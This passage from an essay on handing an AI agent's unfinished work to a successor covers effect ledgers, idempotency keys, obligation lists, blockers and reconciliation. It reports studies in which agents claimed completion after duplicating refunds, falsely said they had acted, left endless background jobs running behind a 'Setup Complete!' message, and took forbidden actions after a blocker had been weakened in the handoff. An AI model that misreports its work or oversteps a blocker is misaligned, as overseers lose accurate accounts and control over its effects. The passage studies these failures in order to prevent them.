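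One answer is to design the list around the people who use it. *Safe Communication at Shift Handover* (Adamson, Lardner and Miller, 1995) describes how BP's Grangemouth refinery in Scotland examined its own handovers in the early 1990s. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, operators had been using plain lined notebooks. Some wrote a lot and others hardly anything, and most entries covered what had happened rather than what still needed doing. Working with the operators, the refinery introduced logbooks with set sections for safety, technical problems, outstanding work and general remarks. Staff then recorded more problems, flagged safety issues and noted times more consistently. This evidence covers the quality of the records, not whether accidents fell. By 2005, BP also owned the Texas City refinery, which still had no policy on shift communication.

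A checklist can also leave room for judgement. I-PASS requires a summary and contingency plans, which can't be produced by ticking boxes, and it ends with the receiver speaking. Questions alone can miss important things, as Clark noted of drivers. A short list of required items followed by open questions guards against both box-ticking and omissions better than either does alone.

False entries are harder to fix, because a better layout doesn't prevent them. They may be a bigger problem with agents, since a language model can write fluent text under every heading whether or not it has checked anything. A completed field is therefore more useful if it points to a record of the check.

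### When the outgoing party is software

The Texas City operator who went home early is the closest of these cases to a crashed agent. That operator had done the work, but a colleague who had only heard about it was left to answer for it. A successor who asks a fresh copy of the model to read and explain the trace is in much the same position. The new copy can report what the trace contains, but it may have to guess why the agent did something or what it planned to do next. An agent that is still running can answer questions itself, though its answers may be unreliable.

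A crash therefore removes HSE's first part, preparation, and most of the second, so the written record has to answer questions that a colleague would normally answer in person. Suppose the agent's note says, "Refunds in progress, attendees notified, venue pending." This is about as useful as "packed raff with raff". A successor would want to ask:

- Which attendees have their money, and did the refund that timed out go through?
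- Which of them have not received an email?
- What is the venue cancellation waiting for, and who can provide it?
- Will anything else happen if I do nothing?

Developers can find such questions through the needs analysis that HSE recommends. For example, they could collect the questions successors ask after real handoffs and add a field for any that recur.

Contingency plans need particular care because a crashed agent can't be asked about them, whereas a doctor who forgets to mention one may still be reachable by phone. The agent therefore needs to save these plans before anything goes wrong and update them as it works, rather than leaving them for a final message.

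Software can replace part of the read-back. A handoff screen could require the successor to enter how many refunds remain, then compare the answer with the effect ledger before accepting the takeover. This would catch a successor who thought the job was finished, but it would miss an error in the ledger itself, which an outgoing colleague might have noticed. A person taking over the conference job has more time for this check than a driver does.

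Software should keep a better record than the night shift at Texas City did, because a harness can log every step as it happens and doesn't rely on an operator who may be tired or leave early. But a full history still has the weakness of Grangemouth's old notebooks. The trace could list every refund and email without stating that 13 people are still waiting for a message.

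## Recording completed side effects

The most basic thing the successor needs to know is what the agent has already done. The trace usually records most of this, but a reader has to find each refund request, match it to a reply that may come much later, and notice when no reply came. The effect ledger matches requests to replies as the agent works. The order in which the harness writes to the ledger is what allows it to survive a crash.

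### Write first, then act

For each refund, the harness takes four steps:

1. Record the intention in storage that survives a crash, including the attendee, the amount and an idempotency key.
2. Send the request with that key.
3. Store the receipt from the payment provider.
4. Mark the outcome as confirmed or failed.

What the successor can conclude depends on where a crash falls:

| Crash | Ledger contains | What the successor can conclude |
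|---|---|---|
| Before step 1 | Nothing | The harness never sent the request |
| Between steps 1 and 2 | Intention | Unknown outcome (in fact, nothing happened) |
| Between steps 2 and 3 | Intention | Unknown outcome (the refund may have gone through) |
| Between steps 3 and 4 | Intention and receipt | The receipt settles the outcome, and someone only has to mark it |
| After step 4 | Complete entry | The outcome is settled |

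If the harness sent the request first and recorded it afterwards, a crash in between could leave a refund missing from the ledger. The successor would then assume that nobody had started it. If the harness records its intention first, the ledger may list a refund that never happened, but it won't omit one that the harness sent.

A crash just before sending a request and a crash just after it leave identical records. The harness can distinguish some of these cases by writing "sending" immediately before it sends the request. If that mark is missing, the request was never sent. If it is present, the outcome is still unknown, because the crash may have come between writing the mark and sending the request.

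*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a runtime for long-lived agents that uses this distinction. If the runtime can certify that sending never began, it abandons the entry and releases any one-time approval reserved for the action. If sending may have begun, it treats the approval as used, leaves the outcome unknown and does not send the request again. It may ask the provider for a receipt only if a developer has installed a way to do so. The runtime never treats a missing response, a timeout or a crash as evidence that an action didn't happen.

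Databases use the same ordering in write-ahead logging. As PostgreSQL's *Write-Ahead Logging (WAL)* explains, a database must save log records to permanent storage before it makes the changes they describe in its data files. According to Postgres Pro's *Write-Ahead Logging (WAL)*, the database can use the log after a crash to redo any changes that had not reached the data files.

An agent's harness can log actions as a database does, but it can't safely redo them automatically. A database can do so because it controls both its log and its data. The harness controls only its log, and a refund takes place in another company's system, so redoing every open log entry could pay people twice.

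### Why a timeout does not mean failure

A timeout means only that no reply arrived in time. The provider may have already made the refund or may still be processing it. An explicit server error can be just as misleading if it comes after the action has taken effect.

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested how agents handle this uncertainty. Li built LIMBO, a simulation of six services, including billing, email and software deployment, and compared what agents did with a hidden record of what had happened. The study covered nine models, twelve kinds of fault and 25,930 runs. After a timeout, agents could not tell whether the original request had worked. Their first action was the same in 87% of paired runs that differed only in that outcome, compared with 82% of pairs with the same outcome.

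Checking whether an action went through before retrying it works well when the action has finished and only the reply is missing. In such runs, the six strongest models almost always checked, and they duplicated an action 0.5% of the time, compared with 18% for two weaker models. But when the original request was still in progress, the six strongest models duplicated it in 56% of runs.

The conference refund shows how that happens. Suppose the request times out at 13:57:40. The agent checks the provider's records at 13:58:00, finds no refund and sends a new request. The original then goes through at 13:58:40, and the attendee receives $400. The check was accurate at the time, but it could not show that the first request would never take effect.

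Li proves that checking alone cannot solve this. Suppose an agent always finishes the job within time *T* of the timeout. If the original request will never take effect, the agent must send another within *T*. Now suppose the original takes effect after a delay *δ* and may take a further *λ* to appear in the provider's records. Until it appears, every check gives the same answer as if the request had been lost. If *δ* > *T* + *λ*, the agent will therefore send another request in this case too, and both will take effect.

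Waiting helps if the provider guarantees a maximum delay, *Δ*, because the agent can wait for *Δ* + *λ* and then check. But few providers publish such a limit. In LIMBO, all 123 agents that waited at least a minute before resending a slow request created a duplicate. Nearly all were using records that updated late, and they counted the documented lag from the moment of the error. They should have counted it from when the original request took effect, but they couldn't know when that was.

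Agents can duplicate more actions when they can check whether the original action took effect. After faults in which it wholly or partly did, the strongest models duplicated 28% of unprotected actions when they could check up-to-date records, and 31% when the records lagged. They duplicated only 13% when they had no way to check, because they usually asked a human operator instead. The simulated operator could see what had really happened, so asking a real person might help less.

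### What idempotency keys fix

With a working idempotency key, the agent doesn't have to guess whether a request went through. It can safely resend the request with the same key, even if the first attempt is still in progress.

In one experiment, Li changed every action that wasn't already safe to repeat so that it accepted a key. In the four models tested, duplicates of slow requests fell from 61% to 9%, and duplicates caused by the network delivering one request twice fell from 74% to 7%. None of the 432 resends of slow requests that reused the original key caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from 56 cases in which the first attempt had no key, 68% of which produced a duplicate, and two in which the agent made up a new key for the retry. These failures are a good reason for the harness to create the key and save it before the first attempt.

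Li also compared keys with waiting when slow requests took anywhere from 40 seconds to two hours:

| Approach | Completed exactly once | Average simulated time |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' usual behaviour | 34% | 2.8 min |
| Wait 5 minutes, then check | 67% | 6.1 min |
| Wait 1 hour, then check | 84% | 49.9 min |
| Keys available, agents attach them | 92% | 0.9 min |
| Keys available, harness attaches them | 94% | 1.5 min |

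Services set their own expiry times for idempotency keys. Chargebee, a billing service, recognises a repeated request for 30 minutes after the original. According to PayMongo's *Idempotent requests*, its keys last 24 hours, and using the same key after that starts a new request. A successor who finds a key in the ledger therefore also needs to know when it expires.

Repeating a request may also be safe without showing whether the first attempt succeeded. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* explains that the payment company saves the first result and returns it for later requests with the same key, even if that result was a server error. The successor could keep getting the same error without learning whether any money had moved. Stripe does not save errors that occur before processing begins, such as a rejection for sending too many requests, so a retry after one of those is a new attempt. Adyen,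 another payment company, answers a duplicate sent too early with "request already processed or in progress", which confirms that the first request arrived but not whether it succeeded.

Many actions don't accept an idempotency key. In LIMBO's standard setup, only two of the eleven kinds of action that were unsafe to repeat accepted one, and Li suspects that many real services do worse. AWS also recommends conditional writes, which change a record only if it is still in the expected state. These work better for updating a ticket's status than for sending an email.

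### Working out what is safe to do next

The right response to an unknown outcome depends on what the provider can guarantee. Zhu and colleagues set out seven things to establish, restated here as questions:

| Capability | Question for the successor |
|---|---|
| Deduplication | Will the provider ignore a repeat with the same key, and until when? |
| Query | Does a check show the current state or the history of each attempt, and how late might it be? |
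| Time limit | By when must a request the provider has accepted take effect? |
| Final response | Does the reply mean the action is finished, or only that the request arrived? |
| Compensation | Can a later action offset this one, and under what conditions? |
| Authorization | Does the provider check permission when it accepts the request or when it carries it out? |
| Resources | What fees, time and number of requests remain before the deadline? |

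Their method then keeps a set of every state that fits the evidence. For the timed-out refund, the set begins as *not done*, *done* and *in progress*. After each action, the method works out how every possible state would have changed and what reply it would have produced, and discards those that don't match the actual reply. In symbols, if *B* is the current set, *a* the action and *o* the reply, the new set is

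*B*′ = { *f*(*s*, *a*) : *s* ∈ *B* and obs(*s*, *a*) = *o* }

where *f* gives the next state and obs the expected reply. If an up-to-date query finds no refund, *done* drops out, but *not done* and *in progress* remain.

The method allows an action only if it would not add a violation, such as a second refund, in any remaining state, however unlikely. It therefore allows resending the refund with a valid key but not without one, because resending without a key would pay twice if the original request were still in progress. The method certifies a task as complete only if the task is complete in every remaining state and will stay complete once any requests in progress have taken effect.

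Zhu and colleagues tested the method with two small open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and GLM-4.7-Flash. Each model ran 29 simulated situations twice, once with only the evidence and once with the evidence and a planner's recommendation for the next action. This made 58 pairs of runs. Software blocked unsafe actions in both conditions. The models reached 30 certified completions with the recommendation and 9 without it. In 21 pairs, only the run with the recommendation succeeded, and no pair had the opposite result.

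The result is weaker evidence about real services than the size of the difference suggests. The researchers gave the planner a complete list of possible outcomes, including how future attempts might turn out, which a real provider would not supply. They had also used all 19 task families while developing the method, and the whole gain came from eight of them. In a separate test without language models, the planner and three simpler sets of rules each certified 28 of 37 situations. Zhu and colleagues did not test whether advice based on the simpler rules would help the models equally well, but the tie suggests that a harness may not need an elaborate planner.

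In some cases, no approach could confirm that an action had succeeded. One simulated provider offered no way to query it. The action had worked, but the available evidence was also consistent with a failure or a request still in progress. The correct ledger entry in such a case is "unknown", even though someone with access to the provider's system could see that the action had succeeded.

### An entry for the timed-out refund

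A useful entry records the evidence and the provider's rules as well as the outcome. Suppose the attendee paid $450, the organiser is refunding $200 of it, and the provider recognises keys for 24 hours. The entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Conference cancellation, refund to attendee 74 |
| Action and target | Refund $200 of the $450 payment with reference P-074 |
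| Authority | Organiser's instruction, Thursday 10:05 |
| Idempotency key | conf-refund-074, valid until Friday 13:57 |
| Intention recorded | Thursday 13:57:08 |
| Request sent | Thursday 13:57:10 |
| Reply | None, timed out at 13:57:40 |
| Receipt | None |
| Outcome | Unknown: not done, done or in progress |
| Checks made | 13:58:00, provider's list showed no refund |
| Provider's time limit | None published |
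| Safe next step | Resend with the same key before it expires |
| Do not | Send the refund with a new key |

In LIMBO, as with some real providers, a second attempt to refund a payment *in full* returns an error, so repeating it is harmless even without an idempotency key. A partial refund may go through twice if the total doesn't exceed the original payment. For example, a provider could accept two $200 refunds on a $450 payment.

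The key in this entry expires about three hours before the venue deadline on Friday. If the provider recognised keys for only 30 minutes, the safe retry would have to happen by 14:27 on Thursday, possibly before anyone had opened the report.

The entry also records the failed search separately from the outcome. If the entry contained only "not refunded", even a careful successor might send the money again.

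### What a log of tool calls misses

One tool call can produce many effects, so a harness that logs every call does not necessarily have an effect ledger. Suppose the agent writes a script to make the remaining 46 refunds and runs it with one command. If the script crashes after the twentieth refund, the log contains one failed command, but 20 people have received their money. Batch requests cause the same problem. In one of LIMBO's faults, a request to add several database rows timed out after adding half of them. The ledger therefore needs one line per effect, and the script has to write the line for each refund before making it.

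Software below the model can also repeat a request without the model seeing it. For example, many client libraries automatically retry after a timeout. When Li added such retries, the share of runs that completed every action exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. A network can also deliver one request twice, so that the provider carries out two actions but the log shows one success. A ledger entry with a receipt could be wrong in the same way, since the receipt for one refund doesn't rule out another.

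Other programs may also cause side effects. The payment provider might email each attendee automatically, or a colleague's software might change the same booking. None of these actions appear in the agent's log, so the ledger has to be compared with the live systems.

Developers can close some of these gaps by limiting how the agent reaches the outside world. In Zhang's runtime, scripts that the agent writes can act only through a single entry point, which checks and records their actions like any others. The runtime does not cover actions that bypass it, and Zhang does not claim that scripts cannot escape its restrictions. A ledger should therefore state which routes it covers. "All refunds made through the payment tool" is more useful than "all refunds" if the agent could also run its own code.

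The agent's closing message is unlikely to fill gaps in the record of side effects. In LIMBO, agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs in which they had duplicated an action. In 80%, they also listed nothing as uncertain.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime, but it doesn't require a list of side effects, receipts or unknown outcomes. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial changes to the system, and to monitoring it in use. The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, including the times of each use and the people who verified the results.

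A log could satisfy the wording of Article 12 and still be of little use to a successor. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* goes further and argues that ordinary logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are not enough to comply when people and AI share high-risk work. It argues that many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight, which these logs do not capture. This is the paper's interpretation of the law, and Article 12 does not explicitly state such a requirement.

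The European Commission's *Article 14*, on human oversight, includes a "stop" button that halts the system in a safe state. It also includes the ability to override or reverse the system's output, as appropriate and proportionate. In practice, reversing a payment or an edited record requires knowing exactly what the system did, but the article does not specify what record should make that possible.

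Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, sets new dates for both:

| High-risk systems | Articles 12 and 14 apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| Products and safety components covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Systems on the market before the relevant date generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change. An agent that cancels conferences would probably not count as high-risk, so its developer or the organisation using it would decide whether to keep a ledger.

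## Listing outstanding obligations and blockers

Suppose the person taking over the conference job opens the effect ledger and finds 74 refunds, 73 confirmed and one unknown. The ledger doesn't show that another 46 people are waiting for their money, because the harness writes an entry only when the agent is about to act, and the agent never got that far with those 46.

More detailed logging would not fix this. To find out what remains, someone has to start with what the organiser asked for and what the agent has promised since, and then take away whatever no longer needs doing:

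*outstanding obligations = (request + promises) − (completed work + released promises)*

The effect ledger records only the completed work. The request and the promises are in the conversation, which is a much less reliable record.

### What an agent can leave outstanding

| Kind of obligation | In the conference job | Where to look for it |
|---|---|---|
| Unfinished part of the request | 46 refunds not started | Organiser's instruction and attendee list |
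| Promise to a third party | A letter for attendee 12 | Messages the agent sent |
| Approval awaited | Finance approval for the venue cancellation | Agent's request to finance |
| Deadline | Venue cancellation, Friday 17:00 | Organiser's instruction |
| Job already scheduled | Reminder to all 120 attendees | Scheduler |
| Resource to release | Temporary payment credential | Payment provider's access settings |

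On Thursday morning, attendee 12 asked for written confirmation of the cancellation for an insurance claim, and the agent replied that it would send a letter by Friday noon.

A pending approval may be resolved without a reply. In the *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, an agent can ask a person a question and set a default answer that applies if nobody replies in time. If the conference agent had done this, the report would need to state the default, which should be no for cancelling a venue, and when it takes effect.

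Deadlines need a calendar alert as well as a line in the report, particularly if the successor is another agent. In *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026), agents worked through a simulated week while deciding whether any postponed task had come due. The best agent, which used GPT-5.4, scored 65.1% on a measure that penalises both missed tasks and false alarms. Newer models may do better, but an alert is still safer than relying on an agent to remember.

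The successor may have to stop jobs that the agent left scheduled or running. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an agent that handed a task to two background scripts, both endless loops, and announced "Setup Complete!" Another agent set up a recurring job to check for messages indefinitely. A report based on the agents' announcements would have left these jobs out.

A task can be finished while its resources are still in use, so they are easy to forget. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) recommends fixed clean-up rules for when an agent terminates, such as cancelling tool calls in progress, revoking access tokens and closing sessions. *AgentEvolver* (2026) describes a system that keeps a process and its errors visible if clean-up misses the shutdown deadline. The handoff report should list that process as an outstanding obligation.

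### Promises, and who can release them

The ledger would list the agent's reply to attendee 12 as a sent email, with a receipt. This makes the reply look finished, although it only created more work.

Agents also make promises they cannot keep. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave models 293 requests that invite a promise, such as a request for a reminder the next day. When the models had no tools and no description of their limits, four small open-weight models made a promise they could not keep in 37.2% of responses and falsely claimed to have already acted in another 8.7%, for a total failure rate of 45.9%. GPT-6.1 Sol, a frontier model, failed in 4.4%, but it also graded the answers, including its own. The grading tended to overcount failures, and a stricter count puts the small models' rate at 31.5% or more.

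Giving the small models a scheduler helped, but they still failed to use it for 7.6% of the promises that required it. Similarly, once an agent is stopped, nobody will carry out the actions it promised, even those it could have completed, unless it has already scheduled them.

Searching the agent's messages after a crash would probably miss some promises, so it is better for the harness to record each promise when the agent makes it. The software that Tang and colleagues used to detect promises found one in only 69% of the responses where human annotators did. The record could follow their definition of a commitment: who must act, for whom, what they must do, any condition that has to hold first, the time allowed, and what would release them from it.

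The last of these matters because colleagues may tell the successor not to bother with something. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* that only the person the agent made the promise to, or someone authorised by that person or the operator's policy, can release the agent from it. Seniority alone is not enough. In their simulated workplace, an agent promised to do something for one person, and in most versions someone later called it off. Without a stated rule, GPT-6.1 Sol dropped the promise in 83% of runs in which an unauthorised peer told it to. Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, had the opposite problem and went ahead in 69% of runs in which the person who had asked for the action cancelled it directly.

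Wei and colleagues then had five models keep a ledger that listed each promise, whom it was for and whether it was still open. The ledger cut the rate at which Qwen3.5-9B carried out promises it had been released from, from 67% to 6%. But without a rule about who could release a promise, the models recorded invalid releases in 42% to 85% of the runs that tested this. GPT-6 Luna's overall accuracy was 49% with the rule alone and 83% with both the rule and the ledger.

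A list of obligations without their status can be worse than no list. Three of the tested models became more likely to carry out promises that had been released when they were shown whom a promise was for but its status was not updated. The list therefore needs a status for each item and the name of whoever last changed it.

### Fixing the list before making a plan

*Do Not Restart*, the source of the earlier invoice example, proposes a method called residual completion for working out what remains at a handoff. It sorts the position into three sets:

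| Set | Meaning | In the invoice task |
|---|---|---|
| *B* | Choices already accepted | The user confirmed invoice INV-42 |
| *K* | Effects that receipts confirm | INV-42 has been paid |
| *O* | Obligations still open | Send the receipt to the verified recipient |

*B* is separate from *K* because a choice can bind the successor before anyone acts on it. Once the user has confirmed INV-42, the successor must not switch to another invoice, even if no money has moved.

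If *s* is the current state and *σ* is the rest of the work, a valid continuation has to satisfy three conditions:

Exec(*σ*; *s*) ∧ Preserve(*σ*; *B*, *K*) ∧ Complete(*σ*; *O*)

The successor's plan for the remaining work must be possible to carry out from the current state. It must preserve the accepted choices and existing effects, so the successor must not pay the invoice again. The successor must also meet every open obligation, including sending the receipt, before reporting success.

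The software finalizes the list of obligations before the successor proposes a plan, so that it can detect any obligation the plan leaves out. Suppose a delivery is still outstanding, but the successor proposes to check the payment and then tell the user that everything is finished. Software that checks one action at a time would allow both steps because each is harmless, and it would miss the delivery because the plan contains no action for it to reject. If the successor also wrote the list, it could leave the delivery out of both the list and the plan, and the two would match.

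The software compares the whole plan with the list before allowing any change to the live systems, because a half-finished plan may be impossible to undo. It then marks an obligation as met only when it has a matching receipt. If a live step fails, the software stops without undoing the steps already taken, and it must build a new list before trying again.

*Do Not Restart* tested the method on five sets of tool-using tasks, with a cheap model starting the work and a stronger one taking over. The comparison was with the strong model doing the whole task:

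| Models | Strong model alone | Residual completion | Cost relative to strong model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, then GPT-5.5 | 69.6% | 70.8% | 34.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, then GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.0% | 70.8% | 22.0% |

These are averages, and the strong model alone did better on some sets. The method's results also depend on the work handed over. When Claude Haiku 4.5 started and GPT-5.6 Sol took over, the pair scored 5.0 points below Sol alone, at 57.4% of the cost.

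Another experiment added the parts of the method one at a time, from the same handoff points, with GPT-5.5 taking over from GPT-5.4-mini:

| What the successor's system used | Success | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| No list | 58.9% | $68.82 |
| Fixed list, with actions checked one at a time | 62.1% | $47.06 |
| Fixed list and a complete plan | 65.4% | $45.25 |
| Fixed list, complete plan and a check before acting | 70.8% | $38.80 |

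The list accounted for about a quarter of the improvement, and using it to make and check a plan accounted for the rest. A human successor could similarly write down the intended steps and compare them with the list before starting.

An audit found that the lists contained 62 of the 68 lasting data changes that the tasks still required, or 91.2%. The six omissions were updates that the request implied without naming the item to change. Later checks caught four of these, but the other two led to false reports of completion. Incomplete plans were more common. Of 43 plans that the software rejected, 25 failed to cover an obligation.

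A plan can therefore match the list perfectly and still leave work undone. The method takes obligations from the original request, and its formal guarantee does not cover information that someone has to pass on in conversation, so it might well miss the letter to attendee 12.

People should still be able to change their minds after the list is fixed. If the organiser decides to keep the venue, the report should show that the organiser released that obligation, and when. If the line were deleted, a reader couldn't tell a legitimate change from an omission.

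### When a blocker turns into a caveat

A report can mention a blocker without stopping anyone. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a summary that needs security approval before anyone shares it outside the company. The handoff describes the approval as a formality that someone can complete later. The next agent notes that approval is missing but asks to send the summary anyway.

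They describe a blocker with four fields, which would look like this for the conference venue:

| Field | What it tells the successor | Venue cancellation |
|---|---|---|
| Stop status | What nobody may do yet | Do not cancel the venue |
| Prerequisite | What has to happen first | Finance approves the cancellation |
| Responsible authority | Who can settle it | Finance manager |
| Fallback | What is allowed in the meantime | Chase finance and ask the venue for more time |

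Sun and colleagues ran 1,296 trials with six model configurations, using invented office tasks such as exporting customer data. In each trial, a reviewer with access to the full policy identified the blocker. A separate model call wrote the handoff, and another chose an action from it without seeing the full policy. Because the reviewer was always correct and the permissions never changed, any loss happened in the handoff.

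| Type of handoff | Blocker weakened or lost | Forbidden action chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Blocker passed on directly | 0% | 0% |
| Ownership deferral | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Repeated compression | 97.2% | 31.9% |

In ownership deferral, the handoff leaves the approval for somebody later in the process to sort out. Repeated compression means summarizing the handoff several times, which the researchers simulated within a single response. Compression damaged more blockers than ownership deferral but led to about half as many forbidden actions. This may be because "someone else will check" sounds like permission to proceed, unlike a gap in a summary. The comparison is rough because the two types came from different groups of trials.

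To test a repair, the researchers took 64 handoffs, nearly all with damaged blockers, and ran each with two executor setups, adding different fields:

| Fields added | Blocker recognised | Forbidden action chosen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 85.2% |
| All four | 99.2% | 0% |
| All except stop status | 40.6% | 7.0% |
| All except one of the other fields | 90.6–92.2% | 0% |

Stop status mattered most. When the handoff omitted it, the models recognised fewer than half of the blockers, even though the handoff still stated which action was forbidden. That statement may explain why they chose that action in only 7.0% of runs.

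A related experiment added one field at a time to newly written handoffs. Adding only the stop status reduced forbidden actions from 81.2% to zero, while adding only the prerequisite left them at 73.4%. An entry like "Venue: awaiting finance approval" is therefore risky, because it contains the prerequisite but no instruction for the successor to wait.

The recipients in all these experiments were models, so any effect on people is an inference. The models were told to treat the handoff as authoritative and not to stop because of caveats alone, which probably made damaged handoffs more dangerous. A person might know the company's policy or call the finance department to check. But people under deadline pressure also skip checks, as they did before the Texas City start-up.

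Prompting the models to check for authorisation reduced forbidden actions to 1.6% without repairing the handoff. A similar check on the "cancel venue" button would be a useful second defence, but it would not correct the report, so the next reader could still be misled.

Agents seem able to describe blockers well when a form requires it. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,149 requests for human help from coding agents that had hit a fault they could not fix. A model judge found the blocker fully described in 99.7% of them, and the condition for resuming work in 99.6%. But 35.7% gave an incomplete account of the agent's progress, including what remained to be done. The form covered the fault, the attempts to fix it and the help required, so its design may be partly responsible. Handoff forms need a separate section for outstanding obligations.

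The agent may also lose a constraint before it writes any report. On long jobs, the software saves space by replacing the earlier conversation with a summary, which is called compaction. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) studied programming tasks with three rules against cheating. On average, about one rule was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth. In real coding sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what to avoid around six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

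An agent can often work out from its files what it was building, but a rule such as "do not cancel without finance approval" may exist only in the conversation. The harness should save such a rule separately as soon as the organiser sets it. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) proposes similar software that extracts the user's constraints and keeps them apart from the summary.

### The conference list

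Here is the list at 14:00 on Thursday, assuming that an event manager takes over:

| Obligation | Owner | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email the 13 people refunded but not told | Event manager | Thursday 17:00* | Ready |
| Stop the reminder to all 120 attendees | Event manager | Friday 09:00 | Ready; goes out if nobody acts |
| Make the 46 refunds not yet started | Event manager | Friday 12:00* | Ready |
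| Send attendee 12 the promised letter | Event manager | Friday 12:00 | Ready |
| Approve or refuse the venue cancellation | Finance manager | Friday 12:00* | Awaiting reply |
| Settle attendee 74's refund | Event manager | Friday 13:57, when the key expires | Unknown outcome; resend with the same key |
| Email the other 47 people | Event manager | Friday 15:00* | Blocked until each refund is confirmed |
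| Cancel the venue | Event manager | Friday 17:00 | Blocked; do not cancel without finance approval |
| Revoke the agent's payment credential | Payments administrator | Friday 17:00* | Ready once the refunds no longer need it |

*Proposed deadline.

The organiser set no deadline for several of these items, so the agent proposes one for each and marks it as proposed. Without that mark, the event manager might rush to meet a deadline the agent made up, or treat the venue's deadline as equally flexible.

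The finance decision and the venue cancellation are on separate lines because they have different owners. If they shared a line, the event manager might wait for finance to cancel the venue while finance assumed the event manager would. Finance's noon deadline leaves five hours to ask the venue for more time.

The event manager can use the labels "ready" and "blocked" to decide where to start. *Auditing Emergent LLM-Agent Collaboration through Cooperation-Obligation Coupling* (2026) uses similar labels for work shared among agents, and counts submitted work as unresolved while it awaits validation. Under the same rule, attendee 74's refund would stay on this list until a receipt arrives.

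Items can also stay on a list too long. Ding and colleagues warn of agents that treat a task as open after someone has completed or cancelled it, or resume it after its preconditions have changed. If Finance approved the cancellation at 14:05, or a colleague stopped the reminder, this list would not show it.

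## Establishing the current state of the systems

The conference list describes the job at 14:00 on Thursday, so someone has to look at the affected systems again before acting on it.

Software for running agents can make this step seem unnecessary, because it often saves and restores something called "state". The word can mean:

- the saved run, which is the conversation and the agent's place in its work
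- the action history, which is what the agent did and what replies it received
- the world state, which is how the accounts, messages and schedules stand now.

The saved run and the action history can both be complete and accurate while the world state has moved on.

### What a saved run restores

OpenAI's tools for building agents can save a paused run and continue it later. OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents* distinguishes three things to save when an agent works in a sandbox, an isolated environment with its own files and commands:

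| OpenAI's term | What it restores | In the conference job |
|---|---|---|
| RunState | Conversation, tool results, approvals and the agent's place in its work | The organiser's request and the replies to the refund requests |
| Session state | A connection to an existing sandbox | The workspace where the agent kept its files |
| Snapshot | Saved files for a new sandbox | A copy of the attendee spreadsheet |

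None of these covers the payment provider's records. The fields listed in OpenAI's *RunState* include usage figures and tool calls awaiting approval, but nothing on the current state of outside systems. They also include earlier tool results, so a restored run may contain an old account balance that looks current.

Approvals can go out of date too. A person can approve a tool for the rest of a run, and the saved run keeps that approval. If the organiser changed their mind overnight, resuming on Friday would restore Thursday's approval. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) calls this an external state mismatch, where software restores a checkpoint whose assumptions no longer hold. In one of its examples, an employee leaves the organisation and the restored checkpoint brings back a recipient list from before they left.

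Saved files can also be incomplete. OpenAI's snapshots skip external storage connected to the sandbox, such as a cloud folder. OpenAI's *Concepts* explains that the manifest lists what a new sandbox starts with, not the files in one already in use. A successor shouldn't treat it as a list of the current files.

Saving a run does not produce a report for the human taking over. According to OpenAI's *Results and state*, a run that pauses for approval may return no final answer, only the calls that need a decision and the state that software needs to resume the run.

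Genkit is Google's framework for building AI applications. Its agent tools, which InfoQ (2026) covered as a preview in July, save messages, generated files, developer-defined data, timestamps and a status. Genkit's *Sessions and state* explains that "completed" means the run has reached a settled point from which it can resume, which includes pausing for a person. A dashboard could therefore show the conference job as "completed" while it waits for finance.

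When a run fails, Genkit saves the conversation up to the last completed round of tool calls and drops any unfinished round. The model can then resume from a tidy conversation, but the request that matters most may be missing. If the run failed while attendee 74's refund was in transit, the snapshot might have no record of that refund. Genkit's version for the Dart programming language rolls back further, to the last successful turn. If an agent had made all 73 refunds within one failed turn, its saved conversation might include none of them, even though the attendees would still have their money.

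Pydantic's *Step Persistence* describes a Python toolkit that handles this better, because it keeps a ledger of tool calls separate from the saved conversation. After a crash, it labels any call that started but never finished as unknown, and developers are supposed to check these calls before resuming the run. However, it records any call that raises an error as failed. If the refund tool raised an error when the request timed out, the ledger would show a failure even though the money may have moved, and the refund would be missing from the list of unresolved calls.

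Test environments can avoid the mismatch because they also control the external systems. *SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark for error recovery, restores the simulated systems and checks their values before the model acts. Nobody can reset a real payment provider this way, so a successor has to find out the current state.

### Reading the systems again

Reconciliation means comparing the agent's records with fresh readings of the systems:

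1. Make sure the agent has stopped. In Genkit's *Background execution*, for example, "aborting" means that the worker has yet to finish stopping, so it may still change things.
2. List what to read. Start with the effect ledger and the obligations, then add any other system the agent could reach, because unlogged effects will be in neither.
3. Read each system directly, with requests that change nothing.
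4. Match records by identifier, such as a payment reference or message number.
5. Mark each item as agreeing, conflicting or unread, and look for records in the system that the ledger lacks.
6. Write down the time of each reading. If the source updates late, also note the time up to which its data is complete.

For the conference, the result might look like this:

| Item | Agent's records, 14:00 | Fresh reading | Read at | Result |
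|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds to attendees 1–73 | Confirmed | 73 refunds with matching receipt numbers | 14:20 | Agree |
| Refund to attendee 74 | Unknown | No refund on payment P-074 | 14:20 | Still unknown |
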